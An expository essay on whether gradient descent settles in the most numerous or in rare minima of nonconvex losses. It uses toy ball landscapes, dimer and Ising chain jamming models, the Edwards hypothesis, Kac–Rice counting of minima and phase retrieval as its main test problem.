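# Whether gradient descent settles in typical or rare minima, and how to test it

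## The question, the hypothesis and the main test problem

Training a machine-learning model usually means minimizing its loss, a function that takes the model's d adjustable numbers (its parameters) and returns a single number measuring how badly the model fits its data. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. On a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, it ends at the bottom. Most losses in machine learning are nonconvex. They can have many separate low points, some much worse than others, and where descent ends then depends on where it starts.

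Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, fitted a model with 200 parameters by running gradient descent from 30 random starting points on the same data. Their loss levels off for large errors, so outliers have little influence. With enough data per parameter, all the runs reached the same minimum. Below a threshold ratio of data to parameters, they ended in very different places. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found a more orderly pattern in small neural networks. They trained one network to imitate another of the same size from 10,000 random starts. The final losses clustered at a few separate levels, each corresponding to a certain number of hidden units pointing the wrong way. When the learner had two more hidden units than its 17-unit target, the final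 losses clustered near zero.

Huang and colleagues could list their families of minima by hand. In many other problems the number of minima grows exponentially with d, so they can't be listed, but we can still ask whether gradient descent gets stuck in the most numerous kind of minimum or in a rare kind. Much of the theory comes from the physics of glasses, which is why the value of the loss is commonly called the energy, usually measured per parameter or per data point.

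### Minima, saddles and basins

In a toy example, each of d parameters is the position of a ball on its own line from −1 to 1. Each line has a left valley with its floor at height 0, a right valley with its floor at height 1, and a ridge between them. The loss is the sum of the d balls' heights. When every ball is at the bottom of a valley, the arrangement is a minimum, because any small move raises the loss. There are 2^d such minima. If one ball is on top of its ridge and the others are at the bottom of their valleys, the arrangement is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but moving that ball off the ridge lowers the loss.

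The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along d perpendicular directions. A minimum has no negative eigenvalues, while a saddle has at least one, and the number of negative eigenvalues is the saddle's index. The Hessian spectrum is the distribution of all d eigenvalues. In large random problems it approaches a smooth curve, such as the semicircle that *High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) derives for a family of models from glass physics. A minimum is marginal when the lower edge of this curve touches zero, which means that some directions are almost flat and the point is on the border between a minimum and a saddle.

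The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends there. In the toy example, each ball rolls into the valley on its own side of the ridge, so every basin is a box with walls at the ridges. Real basins are much harder to describe. Their volumes set the probability of each outcome, but *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) notes that mathematicians have proved very little about them in high dimension. The paper solves one case completely, a ring of n oscillators in which each one pulls on its two neighbours. The ring can come to rest in about n different states, which differ in how many times the phase winds around it, and the basin volumes follow a bell curve in that number. The states with the least winding have the largest basins and the lowest energy. Nearly all the volume of these large basins lies far from the minimum, so exploring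 only the area around the minimum gives almost no idea of the basin's size. The ring has only about n resting states, so it can't test what happens when there are exponentially many, but it shows that basin size can depend strongly on energy.

### Why almost all minima look alike

Ros calls a landscape rugged when the number of minima grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. We can then write the number of minima as exp(dΣ), where Σ is called the complexity. The toy example has 2^d minima because each parameter has an independent choice of two valleys, so its complexity is log 2, about 0.69. In realistic problems, the choice for one parameter restricts the choices for others, which lowers the complexity, sometimes to zero.

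Exponential growth also makes most minima resemble each other. The energy per parameter of a toy minimum is the share of balls in the higher valley. The complexity is 0.69 when that share is one half and 0.61 when it is 30%, and d multiplies this difference in the exponent. With 1,000 balls, the half-and-half minima outnumber the 30% minima by about 5 × 10³⁵ to one. A minimum drawn at random from the full list would therefore almost certainly have a share very close to one half. The same reasoning applies to other quantities that add up contributions from many parameters or data points, such as the Hessian spectrum.

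A typical minimum is of this overwhelmingly common kind, either among all minima or among those at a stated energy. An atypical minimum is of a kind that makes up an exponentially small share of the total. There may still be many atypical minima. The toy example with 1,000 balls has more than 10²⁶⁰ minima of the 30% kind, and a procedure that does not draw blindly could end in one of them on every run.

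### The hypothesis

Gradient descent moves downhill from a random starting point, so it need not reach every minimum with equal probability. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, faced this difficulty in a problem where the predicted minima span a band of energies. The most numerous minima lie at one energy inside the band, and they are marginal. Determining which minima in the band trap the dynamics would, they write, require characterising the basins of attraction, which they call a highly challenging and still open problem. They instead adopt what they describe as a plausible working hypothesis, that the minima that matter for the dynamics are the typical ones, meaning the most numerous. In a footnote they add that this would hold if the basins did not depend on the energy of their minima.

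The balls show why that condition matters. If every ridge is in the middle of its line, all basins have the same volume, a random start sends about half the balls into the higher valley, and descent ends in a typical minimum. If every ridge is moved to the right until only 30% of starting positions lead into the higher valley, descent ends with about 30% of the balls there, in minima that the typical ones outnumber by that factor of 5 × 10³⁵. The minima and their energies are the same in both cases, and the curvatures of the valley floors can be too, so inspecting the minima alone could not reveal the difference.

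Two of the three authors had earlier described the problem in terms of basins in *From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024). That paper states that the success of descent depends on when the bad minima with the largest basins become unstable, since those basins contain practically all starting points. The minima with the largest basins are also the most numerous only if differences in basin size are too small to outweigh the differences in number, which the working hypothesis in effect assumes.

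### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that descent ends in typical minima can mean three things. The weakest version is that descent ends at the energy where minima are most numerous. A stronger version is that the minima it reaches there are also typical in other ways, so that their Hessian spectra and the spread of their errors over the data match those of the great majority at that energy. The strongest is even sampling, which means that descent is equally likely to end in any of the minima. Physicists who study granular matter, such as sand, call a version of this the Edwards hypothesis. Even sampling would guarantee the typical energy and properties, but descent could reach minima with that energy and those properties without sampling evenly.

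To see why, suppose half the balls are red and half are blue, and the ridges are placed so that 70% of starting positions lead to the higher valley for a red ball and 30% for a blue one. Half of all the balls then end up in their higher valley, so the energy is exactly the most common one. But in a typical minimum only half of the red balls are in their higher valley, so descent has reached an exponentially rare kind of minimum at the most common energy. If the higher valley is sharper for red balls than for blue ones, the Hessian spectrum will differ from that of a typical minimum. If red and blue valleys have the same shape, the spectrum will look typical, and the bias could be detected only by recording which individual minima the runs reach.

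Matching energies are therefore rather weak evidence, and matching spectra are better. Whether gradient descent samples minima evenly needs a separate test. The footnote's condition, that basin size does not depend on energy, is enough only for the claim about energy. For gradient descent to find minima with common properties, basin size must also be unrelated to curvature and to anything else that varies among minima of equal energy.

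The two more modest claims are of most practical interest. If they hold, a theorist can predict where training fails without following the training. The theorist can count the minima with the Kac–Rice formula, compute the Hessian at the most numerous ones, and find the conditions under which that Hessian develops a direction of negative curvature towards the right answer. If the claims fail, the count may describe minima that descent never visits, and the theorist has to solve the dynamics, which is usually much harder.

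### Phase retrieval

The main test problem is phase retrieval, which means recovering an unknown unit vector θ∗ in d dimensions, called the signal. The data consist of n random vectors x, whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the absolute value of the projection x·θ∗ for each vector. The name comes from optics, where a detector records the intensity of a light wave but not its phase. Here the numbers are real, so only the sign is lost, and Maillard and colleagues acknowledge that "sign retrieval" would be more accurate.

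Take a candidate vector θ, also of length 1. Write y = x·θ for its output on a data point and y∗ = x·θ∗ for the true output. The loss at that point is

(y² − y∗²)² / (a + y∗²),

and the total loss is the average over all n points. Only squares appear, so the missing signs do no harm to the definition, and θ∗ and −θ∗ both reach a loss of zero. Either one counts as success. The denominator turns the error into a relative one; without it, a few data points with very large y∗ would dominate the sum. The constant a, which Maillard and colleagues mostly set to 0.01, keeps the fraction finite when y∗ is close to zero.

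Differentiating twice with respect to y gives (12y² − 4y∗²) / (a + y∗²). This is the data point's curvature weight, which determines the sign and size of the point's contribution to the Hessian. The weight is negative when |y| is less than about 58% of |y∗|, and these negative weights make the loss nonconvex. The denominator keeps the weight from dropping below −4, so the Hessian spectrum is bounded below.

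For a single data point, the problem resembles the balls, with one valley at y = y∗, another at y = −y∗, and a ridge at zero. But here n data points share d parameters, with n larger than d, so descent cannot choose each sign independently. A candidate can get most of the sizes roughly right with a set of signs that no single signal would produce, and every small change may then make the fit worse.

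The sample ratio α = n/d is the number of measurements per unknown. The overlap q = θ·θ∗ is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the signal. It is 1 or −1 at success and 0 when the candidate contains no information about the signal. The overlap of a random start has magnitude roughly 1/√d, or about 0.04 at d = 512, the dimension Maillard and colleagues use in their simulations. In high dimension, almost the entire sphere lies near q = 0, a region Ros calls the equator, so descent starts there.

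According to figures cited by Bonnaire and colleagues, no method does better than a random guess when α is below 0.5, and a specialised algorithm, approximate message passing, recovers the signal perfectly when α is above 1.13. Plain gradient descent needs far more data. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) reports runs in which the loss stalled on a plateau at α = 6 and fell quickly to zero at 18 and 24. At 12, only some runs succeeded. The exact values depend on the choice of loss and the dimension, so they do not carry over directly to the loss above.

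For that loss, with a = 0.01 and q = 0, Maillard and colleagues calculate that the minima of highest energy turn into saddles with a way down towards the signal at α ≈ 2.76, and those of lowest energy do so at α ≈ 4.39. They conjecture that descent starts to succeed when the minima that trap it become unstable. In very high dimension, descent from a random start should then succeed with fewer than three measurements per unknown if the traps are the highest minima in the band, but need more than four if they are the lowest.

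## How the number of minima and the size of their basins decide where descent ends

Consider all the minima whose energy is close to some value e. There are about exp(dΣ(e)) of them. The basin of each one takes up some share of the starting points, and we can write the average of those shares as exp(dv(e)), so that v(e) is the logarithm of the average basin volume divided by d. The chance that gradient descent ends near energy e is the number of minima there times their average share:

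P(e) ≈ exp(d[Σ(e) + v(e)]).

Because d multiplies the bracket, almost every run ends at the energy where Σ + v is largest. The slope of the sum is zero there, so

Σ′(e) = −v′(e).

The most numerous minima are at the peak of Σ, where Σ′ is zero. Descent can end at that peak only if v is flat there and no other energy gives a larger Σ + v. Both requirements hold if v does not depend on energy, which is the condition in the footnote by Maillard and colleagues.

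In the ball example, when 30% of starting positions lead into the higher valley, each ball in a higher valley multiplies the basin volume by 0.3 and each ball in a lower valley multiplies it by 0.7. So v is a straight line in e with slope −0.85, and it cancels the slope of Σ, +0.85, at exactly e = 0.3. With 1,000 balls, a minimum with 30% of the balls in higher valleys has a basin about 4 × 10⁷³ times as large as one with half the balls in higher valleys. This far more than offsets there being 5 × 10³⁵ times fewer such minima.

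The probabilities of ending at each energy must sum to one, so the maximum of Σ + v is zero. At the energy where descent ends, the average basin therefore fills a fraction of the total volume equal to one over the number of minima at that energy, so measuring the basin's volume also gives the complexity.

An average over the minima at a given energy can hide the fact that a few of them, with huge basins, may account for most of the volume. To see them, we can also sort the minima by a second property x, such as the smallest curvature, and write the chance of ending at e and x as exp(d[Σ(e, x) + v(e, x)]). At fixed energy, the most common value of x is where Σ(e, x) peaks, but descent ends at the value where Σ(e, x) + v(e, x) peaks. In the example of the red and blue balls, basin size varied with x but not with e.

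### How much a small slope matters

Complexity usually has a smooth peak. Krapivsky and Luck (2023), in *A renewal approach to configurational entropy in one dimension*, developed a general way of counting blocked arrangements of particles on a line, and found that the complexity falls off quadratically on both sides of its maximum. A simple model combines such a peak with basins that shrink steadily as the energy rises:

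Σ(e) = Σ₀ − (e − e∗)²/(2s²) and v(e) = v₀ − be.

Here e∗ is the energy of the most numerous minima, s is the width of the peak and b is the rate at which basins shrink. The slope of Σ, −(e − e∗)/s², equals b at e = e∗ − bs², so descent ends there. The complexity at that energy is b²s²/2 below its maximum, so there are fewer minima than at e∗ by a factor of exp(db²s²/2).

If d = 512, as in Maillard and colleagues' simulations, and s = 0.1 and b = 2, values chosen only for illustration, the final energy is only 0.02 below e∗. Minima at that energy are about 28,000 times fewer than at the peak, but their basins are nearly 800 million times larger.

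An experiment could detect a shift of 0.02. In this model the final energy varies between runs by about s/√d, or 0.0044, so averaging over many runs would measure it precisely enough. Knowing e∗ that precisely is harder, because a calculation for infinite d may well be off by 0.02 at d = 512. To rule out even a tenfold rarity, the predicted and observed energies would have to agree within about 0.01, and this margin shrinks as 1/√d in larger problems. Matching energies alone is therefore a weak test of whether minima are typical.

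This kind of rarity can be harmless, though. If the other properties of minima change smoothly with energy, a shift of 0.02 barely alters them, and assuming typical minima still predicts the Hessian quite well. The assumption can mislead when descent is biased in a second property that the energy does not reveal, or when v is steep. In the model, if b exceeds √(2Σ₀)/s, descent ends in the lowest minima in the band. In phase retrieval, a bias that large would change the predicted threshold a lot, because the lowest minima become unstable at a much higher sample ratio than the highest.

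### The Edwards hypothesis

The idea of treating all blocked states as equally likely comes from research on sand and other grains. In experiments that began in the 1960s, researchers put balls of equal size into a container and shook or tapped it until the volume stopped shrinking. According to *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (Baule, Morone and colleagues, 2017), the balls typically filled about 64% of the space, whereas the densest crystal fills 74%. The balls could have jammed in an enormous number of ways, but the density was largely reproducible.

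Physicists explain similar regularities in gases by averaging over all states of the same energy, weighting each equally. Energy is of little use for grains because friction drains it away. In 1989 the physicist Sam Edwards proposed using volume instead. His method predicts a property of a pile by averaging it over every jammed arrangement with the same volume. A quantity he called compactivity plays the role of temperature. The theory assumes that the grains explore the jammed arrangements and that all of these are equally probable. As Baule and colleagues point out, others have disputed these assumptions.

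Edwards meant his hypothesis for slow compaction and gentle tapping, where a pile keeps jumping from one jammed arrangement to the next. Godrèche and Luck, in *Metastability in zero-temperature dynamics*, describe how physicists extended it to any system with many blocked states, including one that starts at random, runs downhill once and stops. Such a system never explores the other blocked states, so they can be equally likely only if their basins are the same size.

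The hypothesis is usually stated for a fixed energy or density, where it means that v(e, x) does not depend on x. It does not predict which energy the system reaches. Sampling all blocked states equally, whatever their energy, requires v to be constant. Godrèche and Luck report that the fixed-energy version holds for the slow relaxation of some mean-field models, in which every unit interacts with every other. It is also a good numerical approximation for some gently tapped systems. Researchers have since measured basin volumes directly in jammed packings.

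### Dimers on a line

For one-way dynamics on a line, we can calculate both the number of blocked states and the outcome exactly. The oldest example is a model that the chemist Paul Flory solved in 1939 to describe reactions along a polymer chain. Dimers, each two sites long, arrive at random places on an empty line of sites. A dimer sticks if both of its sites are empty; otherwise it leaves. Dimers that stick never move, and the line is blocked, or jammed, when no two neighbouring sites are empty.

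This process has discrete states and random moves, with no gradient to follow, but it resembles descent if we take the share of empty sites as the energy. Every landing lowers the energy, no move is undone, and the process stops at the first jammed state it reaches. The order in which dimers try the sites corresponds to the starting point, and the size of a jammed state's basin is the share of orders that lead to it.

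To find the final coverage, let c(n) be the probability that n given neighbouring sites are all still empty at time t. A dimer can spoil the run by landing inside it, which it can do in n − 1 ways, or by overlapping one of its two ends, which requires one more empty site. If each pair of sites receives one attempt per unit of time on average,

dc(n)/dt = −(n − 1)c(n) − 2c(n + 1).

If the line starts empty, the solution is c(n) = exp[−(n − 1)t − 2(1 − exp(−t))]. After a long time a single site is still empty with probability exp(−2), so the dimers cover 1 − exp(−2), or 86.47%, of the line.

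In a jammed state, the gap between neighboring dimers is either zero or one site, so the line splits into blocks of two sites (a dimer alone) and three sites (a dimer and a gap). A line of L sites starts with one of these two blocks, so the number of jammed states satisfies J(L) = J(L − 2) + J(L − 3). This number grows as x^L, where x³ = x + 1, so x ≈ 1.3247. In a jammed state drawn uniformly at random, 1/x² ≈ 57% of the blocks have two sites and 1/x³ ≈ 43% have three. The average block is 2.43 sites long and the dimer covers two of them, so the most numerous jammed states have a coverage of 82.30%.

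The dynamics ends at a higher coverage because denser states have larger basins. Krapivsky (2020), in *Large Deviations in One-Dimensional Random Sequential Adsorption*, calculated the extreme cases in an equivalent model, where single particles land on sites and keep both neighbouring sites empty. The chance of ending in the sparsest state on L sites is 3^(−L/3), and the chance of ending in the densest falls as 1.1997^(−L). With 99 sites there is exactly one state of each kind, and the densest is about 100 million times more likely. To build the sparsest state, each particle must land on the middle site of its own group of three, so at every step only a third of the available sites are suitable. For the densest state, the first particle can land on any odd-numbered site, slightly more than half the sites.

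Krapivsky and Luck (2022), in *Jamming and metastability in one dimension*, listed all the basins for small versions of a related puzzle, the Riviera model. Houses go up in random order on a row of plots along a beach, and each must keep its sunlight from at least one side. A row of eight plots has 12 possible final states, and there are 40,320 orders in which to try the plots. The only state with four houses results from 1,120 of these orders and the only state with six from 10,744, whereas basins of equal size would each contain 3,360. Between 2,386 and 3,496 orders lead to each of the ten states with five houses, so basins also differ in size among states of equal density.

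### Counterexamples from the Ising chain

The Ising chain is a row of spins, each pointing up or down, whose energy is lowest when all neighbours agree. In the zero-temperature version that Godrèche and Luck review, a spin flips only if the flip lowers the energy, so it must disagree with both neighbours. A bond between two neighbouring spins is filled if they agree and empty if they disagree. Every flip fills two neighbouring empty bonds, so this is the dimer problem again, except that a random start already has half the bonds filled. The chain stops with 81.6% of its bonds filled, compared with 72.4% in the most numerous blocked states.

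De Smedt, Godrèche and Luck, in *Jamming, freezing and metastability in one-dimensional spin systems*, solved this chain and a second one in which independent spins sit in a magnetic field. Treating up spins as filled sites, an empty site in the second chain can fill only while at least one of its neighbours is empty. Both chains stop when no two empty sites are adjacent, so they have the same blocked states. They also have the same energy function of the filled sites and the same random start. But the second chain stops with 69.7% of its sites filled, which is below the most common value among the blocked states, whereas the first stops above it. They differ because the first chain fills both sites of an isolated empty pair, while the second fills only one. Counting the blocked states therefore cannot predict which of these two outcomes will occur.

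The following table compares the final densities that Krapivsky and Luck give with the densities of the most numerous blocked states. The last column uses the exact complexities to estimate, for a line of 1,000 sites, how many times more blocked states there are at the most common density than at the final density.

| Model | Most numerous density | Final density | Times fewer at the final density |
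|---|---|---|---|
| Riviera houses | 0.577 | 0.600 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Dimers | 0.823 | 0.865 | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Ising chain, neighbours interact | 0.724 | 0.816 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ising chain, spins in a field | 0.724 | 0.697 | 60 |

Krapivsky and Luck call this a universally weak violation of the Edwards hypothesis. The violation is weak for the densities, which are off by 4% to 13%, but strong for which states the dynamics reaches, because the last column grows exponentially with the length of the line.

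For the chain with interacting neighbours, the exact solution gives the probability of each final energy, and the count gives the number of states at that energy. Dividing the probability by the number of states gives the average basin size. If energy per spin is scaled so that full agreement is −1, b is about 0.49 at the final energy, and s² is about 0.358 at the peak of the complexity. The simple model's formula then predicts a shift of 0.175, close to the exact 0.185.

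Camia, in *A Note on Edwards' Hypothesis for Zero-Temperature Ising Dynamics*, proves that even sampling fails, without solving the dynamics. The proof concerns the case where the spins two and three places away from a chosen spin, on both sides, have all ended up pointing up. The three spins in the middle then have four possible blocked arrangements: all up, all down, or one of two arrangements with the chosen spin and one neighbour down. If all blocked states were equally likely, the chosen spin would point up with probability one quarter. But spins in this model only pull their neighbours into agreement, so by a theorem of Harris, learning that other spins ended up pointing up cannot lower the chance that this one did. Without that information, the chance is one half by symmetry. The probability is therefore at least one half, which contradicts even sampling. Camia extends the argument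 to the honeycomb lattice and to square and cubic lattices of any higher dimension.

This rules out equal basins across all energies. Camia also argues against equal basins at the energy the chain reaches, but that calculation seems to contain an error. It adds 2 to the energy for two disagreeing bonds, when the energy function adds 4. With 4, uniform sampling at fixed energy puts the chosen spin up about 70% of the time, which is compatible with the bound.

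Exact correlations show that the final states are atypical even among states of the same energy. Godrèche and Luck compared how strongly two bonds a given distance apart are correlated in the states the chain reaches and in an even sample with the same energy. The correlations are equal for adjacent bonds. Two places apart, the correlation is 0.049 in the states the chain reaches and 0.031 in the even sample, but ten places apart it is about 24 times weaker in the states the chain reaches. In an even sample, the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each step. Under the dynamics, it shrinks roughly as one over a factorial, because one site can influence another n places away only if a series of moves between them happens in the right order. An even sample at the correct energy still gets many averages nearly right. For example, it underestimates the variance of the final energy by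 only about 7%.

These errors may be larger or smaller in phase retrieval. In the chains, each site interacts only with its neighbours, while each data point in phase retrieval involves all d parameters. That makes phase retrieval more like the mean-field models in which slow relaxation samples minima evenly. But long-range interactions don't guarantee even sampling. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a magnet in which every spin interacts with every other, descent ends in atypical minima.

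## Counting minima and predicting what a typical one looks like

We could count the jammed states of a line of dimers by adding one block at a time. A smooth loss has no such blocks, so theorists instead calculate the average number of minima over random data sets. The same calculation predicts the energy, Hessian spectrum and label distribution of almost all of those minima, which are the typical minima in the working hypothesis.

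### The Kac–Rice formula

Pacco (2025), in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, traces the method to 1943, when the mathematician Mark Kac calculated the average number of real roots of a polynomial with random coefficients. If the coefficients are independent standard Gaussian numbers, on average only about 3.6 of the 100 roots of a degree-100 polynomial are real. The formula is also named after Stephen Rice, who studied the zeros of random functions.

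The simplest case is a smooth random function f on a circle. Its stationary points are where the slope f′ is zero. To count them, we measure the stretches of the circle on which the slope is within ε/2 of zero, for some tiny ε. The stretch around each stationary point has length ε/|f″|, because the slope changes faster where the curvature is larger. If we multiply the length of each stretch by |f″| and divide by ε, every stationary point contributes one. The expected number per unit length is therefore the probability density of a zero slope, times the average of |f″| given that the slope is zero.

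Suppose the slope and the curvature at each position are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The probability density of the slope at zero is 1/(σ₁√(2π)), and the average of |f″| is σ₂√(2/π). Multiplying them gives the average number of stationary points per unit length, σ₂/(πσ₁). For a random wave with k periods around a circle of length 2π, σ₂/σ₁ equals k, so the formula gives 2k stationary points, which matches the wave's k peaks and k troughs.

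Without the absolute value, each peak would cancel a trough, so the average of f″ and the count would both be zero. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking*, explains that the same cancellation happens in any dimension. It leaves a number that depends only on the shape of the space. On an ordinary sphere, for example, the number of minima plus maxima minus saddles is always two, however rugged the landscape is.

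For a loss with d parameters, the slope becomes the gradient and |f″| becomes the absolute determinant of the Hessian, which is the product of the sizes of its eigenvalues. For candidates θ on a sphere, the formula reads

expected number = ∫ p(θ) · E[ |det Hess(θ)| given a zero gradient at θ ] dθ.

Here p(θ) is the probability density of a zero gradient at θ, and the integral is over the whole sphere. To count only the stationary points with a certain energy, overlap or index, we include only those cases in the expectation.

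### Why the label distribution is enough

In a Gaussian landscape, where the loss is a Gaussian random function, the gradient and the Hessian at any one point are independent, as Kent-Dobias notes, so the average splits into two simpler ones. When the loss is a sum over data points, the same data produce both the gradient and the Hessian, so the average does not split this way. Maillard and colleagues build on a 2020 calculation by Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli, which solves this problem by fixing the labels first.

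For a given candidate θ, we can split each data vector x into three parts. Its projection on θ gives the output y, and its projection on the signal gives the true output y∗. The remaining d − 2 coordinates form a vector z at right angles to both. The loss at the data point depends only on y and y∗. Write ℓ′ for its first derivative with respect to y, and F for its second derivative, which is the curvature weight. In the remaining d − 2 directions, the gradient is the average over data points of

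ℓ′(y, y∗) z,

and the Hessian is the average of

F(y, y∗) zzᵀ,

minus the average of yℓ′ in every direction, a correction for the curvature of the sphere.

The vectors z are Gaussian noise, independent of the labels, so the n pairs (y, y∗) determine the probability density of a zero gradient and the likely size of the determinant. The order of the data points makes no difference, so only the distribution of the pairs over the plane matters, which is called the label distribution, ν.

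The expected number of stationary points is then a sum over all possible label distributions. Each contributes a term that is exponential in d, so the largest term dominates. The complexity at overlap q and energy e is

Σ(q, e) = ½(1 + log α) + ½ log(1 − q²) + max [ L(ν) − ½ log A(ν) − αD(ν) ],

where the maximum runs over the label distributions that have average loss e and no slope towards the signal.

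The term ½ log(1 − q²) measures how much of the sphere lies at overlap q. At d = 512, about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as much of the sphere lies at the equator (q = 0) as at q = 0.4.

At a randomly chosen candidate, the label pairs are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with correlation q. The probability that n such draws look like some other distribution ν is about exp(−nD(ν)), where D(ν) is the relative entropy between the two distributions. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin that come up 70% heads, D is 0.082 and the probability is roughly 10⁻³⁶. Because n = αd, the log of the probability is about −αD(ν) per parameter.

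A(ν) is the average of ℓ′². Given the labels, each component of the gradient is Gaussian with variance A/n, so its density at zero is higher when A is smaller. This term favours label distributions in which most data points have a small slope ℓ′, for instance because y already matches y∗ in size.

L(ν) is the log-determinant term, the average logarithm of the absolute eigenvalues. It corresponds to |f″| on the circle. The determinant is random even when the labels are known, but its logarithm per parameter hardly varies. The probability that the whole spectrum shifts noticeably is of order exp(−cd²) for some constant c > 0, too small to affect a count that grows or shrinks exponentially in d.

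A label distribution with a low loss is very unlikely at any one candidate point, but the sphere has exponentially many candidates. Minima exist when there are enough candidates to make up for the low probability. For a fixed ν, the penalty αD grows in proportion to the amount of data, so more data tends to remove bad minima.

### From labels to the Hessian

In the example of the balls, nearly all minima had half the balls in the higher valley. Similarly, nearly all the stationary points in the count have the label distribution that maximises the bracket, because stationary points with any other distribution are exponentially rarer. This predicts a whole distribution over the plane, which is much more detailed than predicting the energy.

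The curvature weights follow by calculating F for each pair of labels. The Hessian spectrum follows from the weights through an equation that Marchenko and Pastur found in 1967. For each complex number z with a positive imaginary part, we solve

z = −1/g + α · average of F/(α + gF)

for g. As z approaches a point on the real line, the imaginary part of g divided by π gives the density of eigenvalues there. The correction for the sphere then shifts the whole spectrum sideways.

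If all weights were 1, the eigenvalues would range from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)², or from 0.25 to 2.25 at α = 4. This spread comes only from the limited number of data points and disappears as α grows. In phase retrieval, the weights differ and some are negative, which can push the lower edge of the spectrum to zero or below.

For minima, Maillard and colleagues reduce the search over all distributions on a plane to a search for eight numbers. The best ν is the original Gaussian multiplied by an exponential factor, and most of the eight numbers set how strongly that factor favours or penalises certain labels. A laptop solves the problem in about a minute. They derive this reduction by the standards of theoretical physics and do not prove it rigorously. They also cannot rule out that the search has several solutions, although they never found more than one for minima.

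### Separating minima from saddles

To count minima, we must exclude every stationary point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The calculation can do this only approximately, because it describes the distribution of eigenvalues as a smooth curve, and a single negative eigenvalue in a very large Hessian doesn't change that curve. Requiring that the curve not extend below zero therefore excludes saddles with many descending directions but not those with only a few. Kent-Dobias acknowledges the same limitation in his own method.

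*Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025) uses the number of points that pass this test as an upper bound on the number of minima. For phase retrieval, that bound is of little use near the equator. Maillard and colleagues find that at q = 0 the bound stays exponentially large however much data there is, although earlier work had shown that the bad minima disappear at some finite α.

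The limit of unlimited data suggests why. The loss then depends only on q, and θ and −θ have the same loss, so the equator is level. It is also a ridge. For a = 0.01, the curvature across it, in the direction of the signal, is about −129. With a large but finite amount of data, random fluctuations create small dips and bumps along the ridge. A point at the bottom of a dip is a minimum along the ridge, but the loss still falls towards the signal, so the point is a saddle with very few descending directions. There can be exponentially many such saddles.

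Maillard and colleagues exclude these points by also requiring that the loss not curve downwards in the direction of the signal. This condition is easy to add because the labels alone determine the curvature in that direction. At q = 0, the curvature is the average of F·y∗² − yℓ′. The following table compares the four counts at a = 0.01 and q = 0, ordered so that no count can be larger than the one below it.

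| What is in the count | Where the count vanishes |
|---|---|
| Minima | No exact calculation, but at or below α ≈ 7.49 |
| Saddles with few descending directions, and minima, where the signal direction does not descend | α ≈ 7.49 |
| All saddles with few descending directions, and minima | At no finite α |
| All stationary points | At no finite α |

The added condition does not exclude every saddle, because a surface can curve upwards along two axes and still curve downwards between them. For example, a 2×2 Hessian with 1s on the diagonal and 2s off it has curvature 1 along each axis but an eigenvalue of −1 in the direction (1, −1). In phase retrieval, the condition can similarly miss a descending direction that points only partly towards the signal, and finding that direction takes a separate calculation.

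### Averages over data sets

The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of minima over all random data sets. The logarithm of this average, divided by d, is the annealed complexity. The quenched complexity is calculated by taking the logarithm of the number of minima for each data set, averaging these logarithms, and dividing by d. It describes the data set that a user is likely to have, and it never exceeds the annealed complexity.

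Suppose nearly all data sets have exp(0.1d) minima, but a fraction exp(−0.1d) have exp(0.3d). The rare data sets contribute exp(0.2d) to the average, far more than all the others together, so the annealed complexity is 0.2 while the quenched complexity is 0.1. The annealed calculation also predicts the wrong properties for a typical minimum, because nearly all the minima in its average belong to data sets that almost nobody would draw.

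A negative annealed complexity is strong evidence that a typical data set has no minima. The probability that a data set has at least one minimum cannot exceed the average number of minima, so if that average shrinks exponentially with d, nearly every data set has none. A positive annealed complexity is much weaker evidence that a typical data set has minima. If a share exp(−0.1d) of data sets had exp(0.3d) minima each and the rest had none, the annealed complexity would still be 0.2.

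The usual way to calculate the quenched complexity is to consider several copies of the parameters on the same landscape. The Kac–Rice formula must then require a zero gradient at every copy simultaneously, which makes the Hessians harder to handle. Maillard and colleagues calculate only the annealed complexity and say it is an open question whether it equals the quenched complexity in their problem. They therefore describe their predictions for the Hessian and the labels as approximations.

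The two approximations, averaging over data sets and including some saddles, can raise the complexity but never lower it. The value of α at which the calculated number of minima vanishes is therefore an upper limit on where the minima actually disappear. The approximations could shift the predicted label distribution and spectrum in either direction, so those predictions need to be compared with simulations.

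### Typical minima in phase retrieval

At a = 0.01 and q = 0, Maillard and colleagues find minima throughout a band of energies when α is small. The complexity is zero at both ends of the band and rises to a single peak at the typical energy. As α increases, the band narrows and the peak gets lower, until at α ≈ 7.49 the peak reaches zero and the band disappears. Physicists call this topological trivialisation, and the value of α at which it happens is the trivialisation threshold.

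Shortly before that, near α = 7.0, the curve of typical energy against α has a kink. Below the kink, the condition on the signal direction makes no difference, because the most numerous points with few descending directions already satisfy it. Above the kink, the energy at the most numerous such points decreases towards the signal, and points that satisfy the condition are exponentially rarer.

Even the lowest minima become unstable at α ≈ 4.39, which the count does not detect. The points it includes between 4.39 and 7.49 are therefore saddles, so 7.49 is a considerable overestimate of the data needed to remove the bad minima. The thresholds also depend on the loss and generally rise as a increases.

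The complexities near the threshold are small. At α = 6.5 the peak is about 0.007. If we ignore factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, this corresponds to only about 36 points for d = 512, but more than 10³⁰ for d = 10,000. For d = 512, the argument that typical minima vastly outnumber all others is therefore weak at this α, though it is stronger at lower α, where the complexity is larger.

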